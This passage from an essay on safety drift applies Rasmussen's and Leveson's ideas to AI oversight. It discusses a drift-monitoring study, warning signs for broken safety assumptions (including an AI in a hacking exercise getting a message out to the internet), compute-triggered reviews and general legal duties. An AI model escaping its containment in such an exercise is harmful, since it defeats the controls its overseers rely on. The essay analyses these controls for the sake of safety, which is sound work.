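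This is a strong objection to explaining past accidents by drift. It would be weaker if someone could measure drift as it happens, which Krasnovsky (2026) tries to do for ordinary software in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*.

The software in the study fetched product and currency information for a demonstration web shop and retried failed requests. Retrying helps some requests succeed but adds work, so Krasnovsky limited retries to 50% of all attempts. In two test runs, retries made up 20 of 120 attempts for product requests, or 16.7%. A snapshot would show the same comfortable margin in both runs, but the share was falling in one and rising toward the limit in the other.

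Krasnovsky then separates a change in behaviour from a change in the rules:

change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share

With a limit of 50% and a share of 16.7%, the margin was 33.3 percentage points. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20%, the margin fell to 3.3 points, although the software's behavior had not changed. An AI company could use the same calculation to check whether it seems further from a threshold because its models are safer or because it has moved the threshold. But the calculation measures distance from the declared limit, so it misses cases like the rusting bridge, where the real danger may start somewhere else.

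Krasnovsky also tested a fixed list by splitting, merging and replacing parts of the software during the runs. A monitor that kept the original list of parts could make only 129 of 362 assessments, and 48 of those were wrong about whether the software was within its limit. Monitors with an updated list made 304 assessments, all correct.

So people can detect some kinds of drift before an accident. However, Krasnovsky scripted the faults and chose the limits, and has not shown that crossing those limits leads to real failures. The method also leaves out pressure from managers and competitors, which causes the drift in Rasmussen's theory.

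### Visible boundaries and warning signs

Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them. At Zeebrugge, the captain could not see the bow doors from the bridge. Captains in the company had asked for a light that would show whether the doors were closed, but managers had turned them down. The light would have been cheap, and it would have alerted the captain to open doors whatever the reason they were open.

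He was more doubtful about simply widening the safety margin, because people adapt to it. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, may use up the extra safety by driving faster. He suggested that working close to a known boundary could be safer than keeping a large margin that would shrink unpredictably under pressure.

The difficulty is knowing where the boundary is. Cook and Rasmussen write that only accidents give unambiguous information about its location, and nobody wants to find the boundary for biological weapons through an accident. Anthropic has had the same problem with its biology thresholds. A developer can more easily make the limits of its own controls visible, such as how many changes an agent can make before staff can stop it.

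Leveson's remedy, as at Moerdijk, is to write down the assumptions that make a system safe and keep checking them. For each one, an analyst chooses a warning sign that it is no longer true and decides in advance who will do what if the sign appears. Rasmussen similarly held that once society accepts a plant on the basis of a risk analysis, the assumptions in that analysis should become requirements for running the plant. For the cases in earlier sections, such a record might include:

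| Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The nut in the airliner's tail wears slowly enough for the greasing schedule | Wear increases faster from one check to the next |
| Pharmacists check the hospital agent's orders carefully | They miss more of the wrong orders that a tester plants |
| An AI in a hacking exercise has no connection to the internet | A test message gets out |
| A study of a model's abilities still applies when it is published | The developer releases a stronger model first |

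This connects a list to the conditions that make it valid, so it deals with both drifting practice and changing models. It takes work to maintain, though, and only covers assumptions that somebody has noticed. A warning sign is also useless unless it leads to a clear decision. Alaska's mechanics did not have to track wear over time. In 1997 they measured the wear on the aircraft that later crashed and found it exactly at the permitted limit, but the rules were unclear about what to do. They measured again several days later, got a better result and returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part.

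### Reviews triggered by change

A company can also tie its reviews to changes in the model instead of the calendar. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements.

Suppose effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's own illustration of a normal pace. It then takes

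log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months, to grow fourfold. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, it takes a little under four months. The reviews speed up with the technology, and nobody has to rewrite the policy.

Thorough reviews take time, however, and Anthropic found that reviews every three months left its teams too little time to test comprehensively and improve their methods. A trigger based on compute also misses changes in how people use a model. If a hospital lets its agent order drugs instead of only suggesting them, the risk changes a great deal even though the model is the same. The hospital would need its own trigger for a review, such as giving the agent a new permission.

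### General duties instead of detailed rules

Lawmakers face the same problem over a longer period. Rasmussen cites an estimate that US regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop adequate detailed rules. At that pace, regulators who started on rules for language models in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, would finish between 2029 and 2033, and their early work would have been based on chat interfaces.

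Rasmussen describes a general duty as the alternative. US employers must provide a workplace free from "recognised hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and each employer works out how. The people who know the workplace then write the detailed rules and can change them quickly. A similar duty for AI could cover the 3,000 hospitals that misread a drug code.

Critics of general duties worry that they are too loose, are hard to enforce and leave too much to companies. Rasmussen reports that governments have typically responded by making companies document how they meet the duty and disclose this to the regulator, local officials and the people at risk. The companies also need staff who understand the hazards. A large AI developer probably has such staff, but a small hospital that uses the developer's model may not.

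The word "recognised" also limits the duty. If no one has yet realised that a change to a drug code can mislead thousands of agents at once, a hospital could argue that the hazard was not recognised. A general duty therefore spares lawmakers from predicting every hazard, but someone still has to find the hazards and make them known.

Anthropic's policy no longer lists required controls for future models, because Anthropic found such a list "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Without such a body, a developer under competitive pressure judges its own argument, and can relax its standard of proof without changing the policy.
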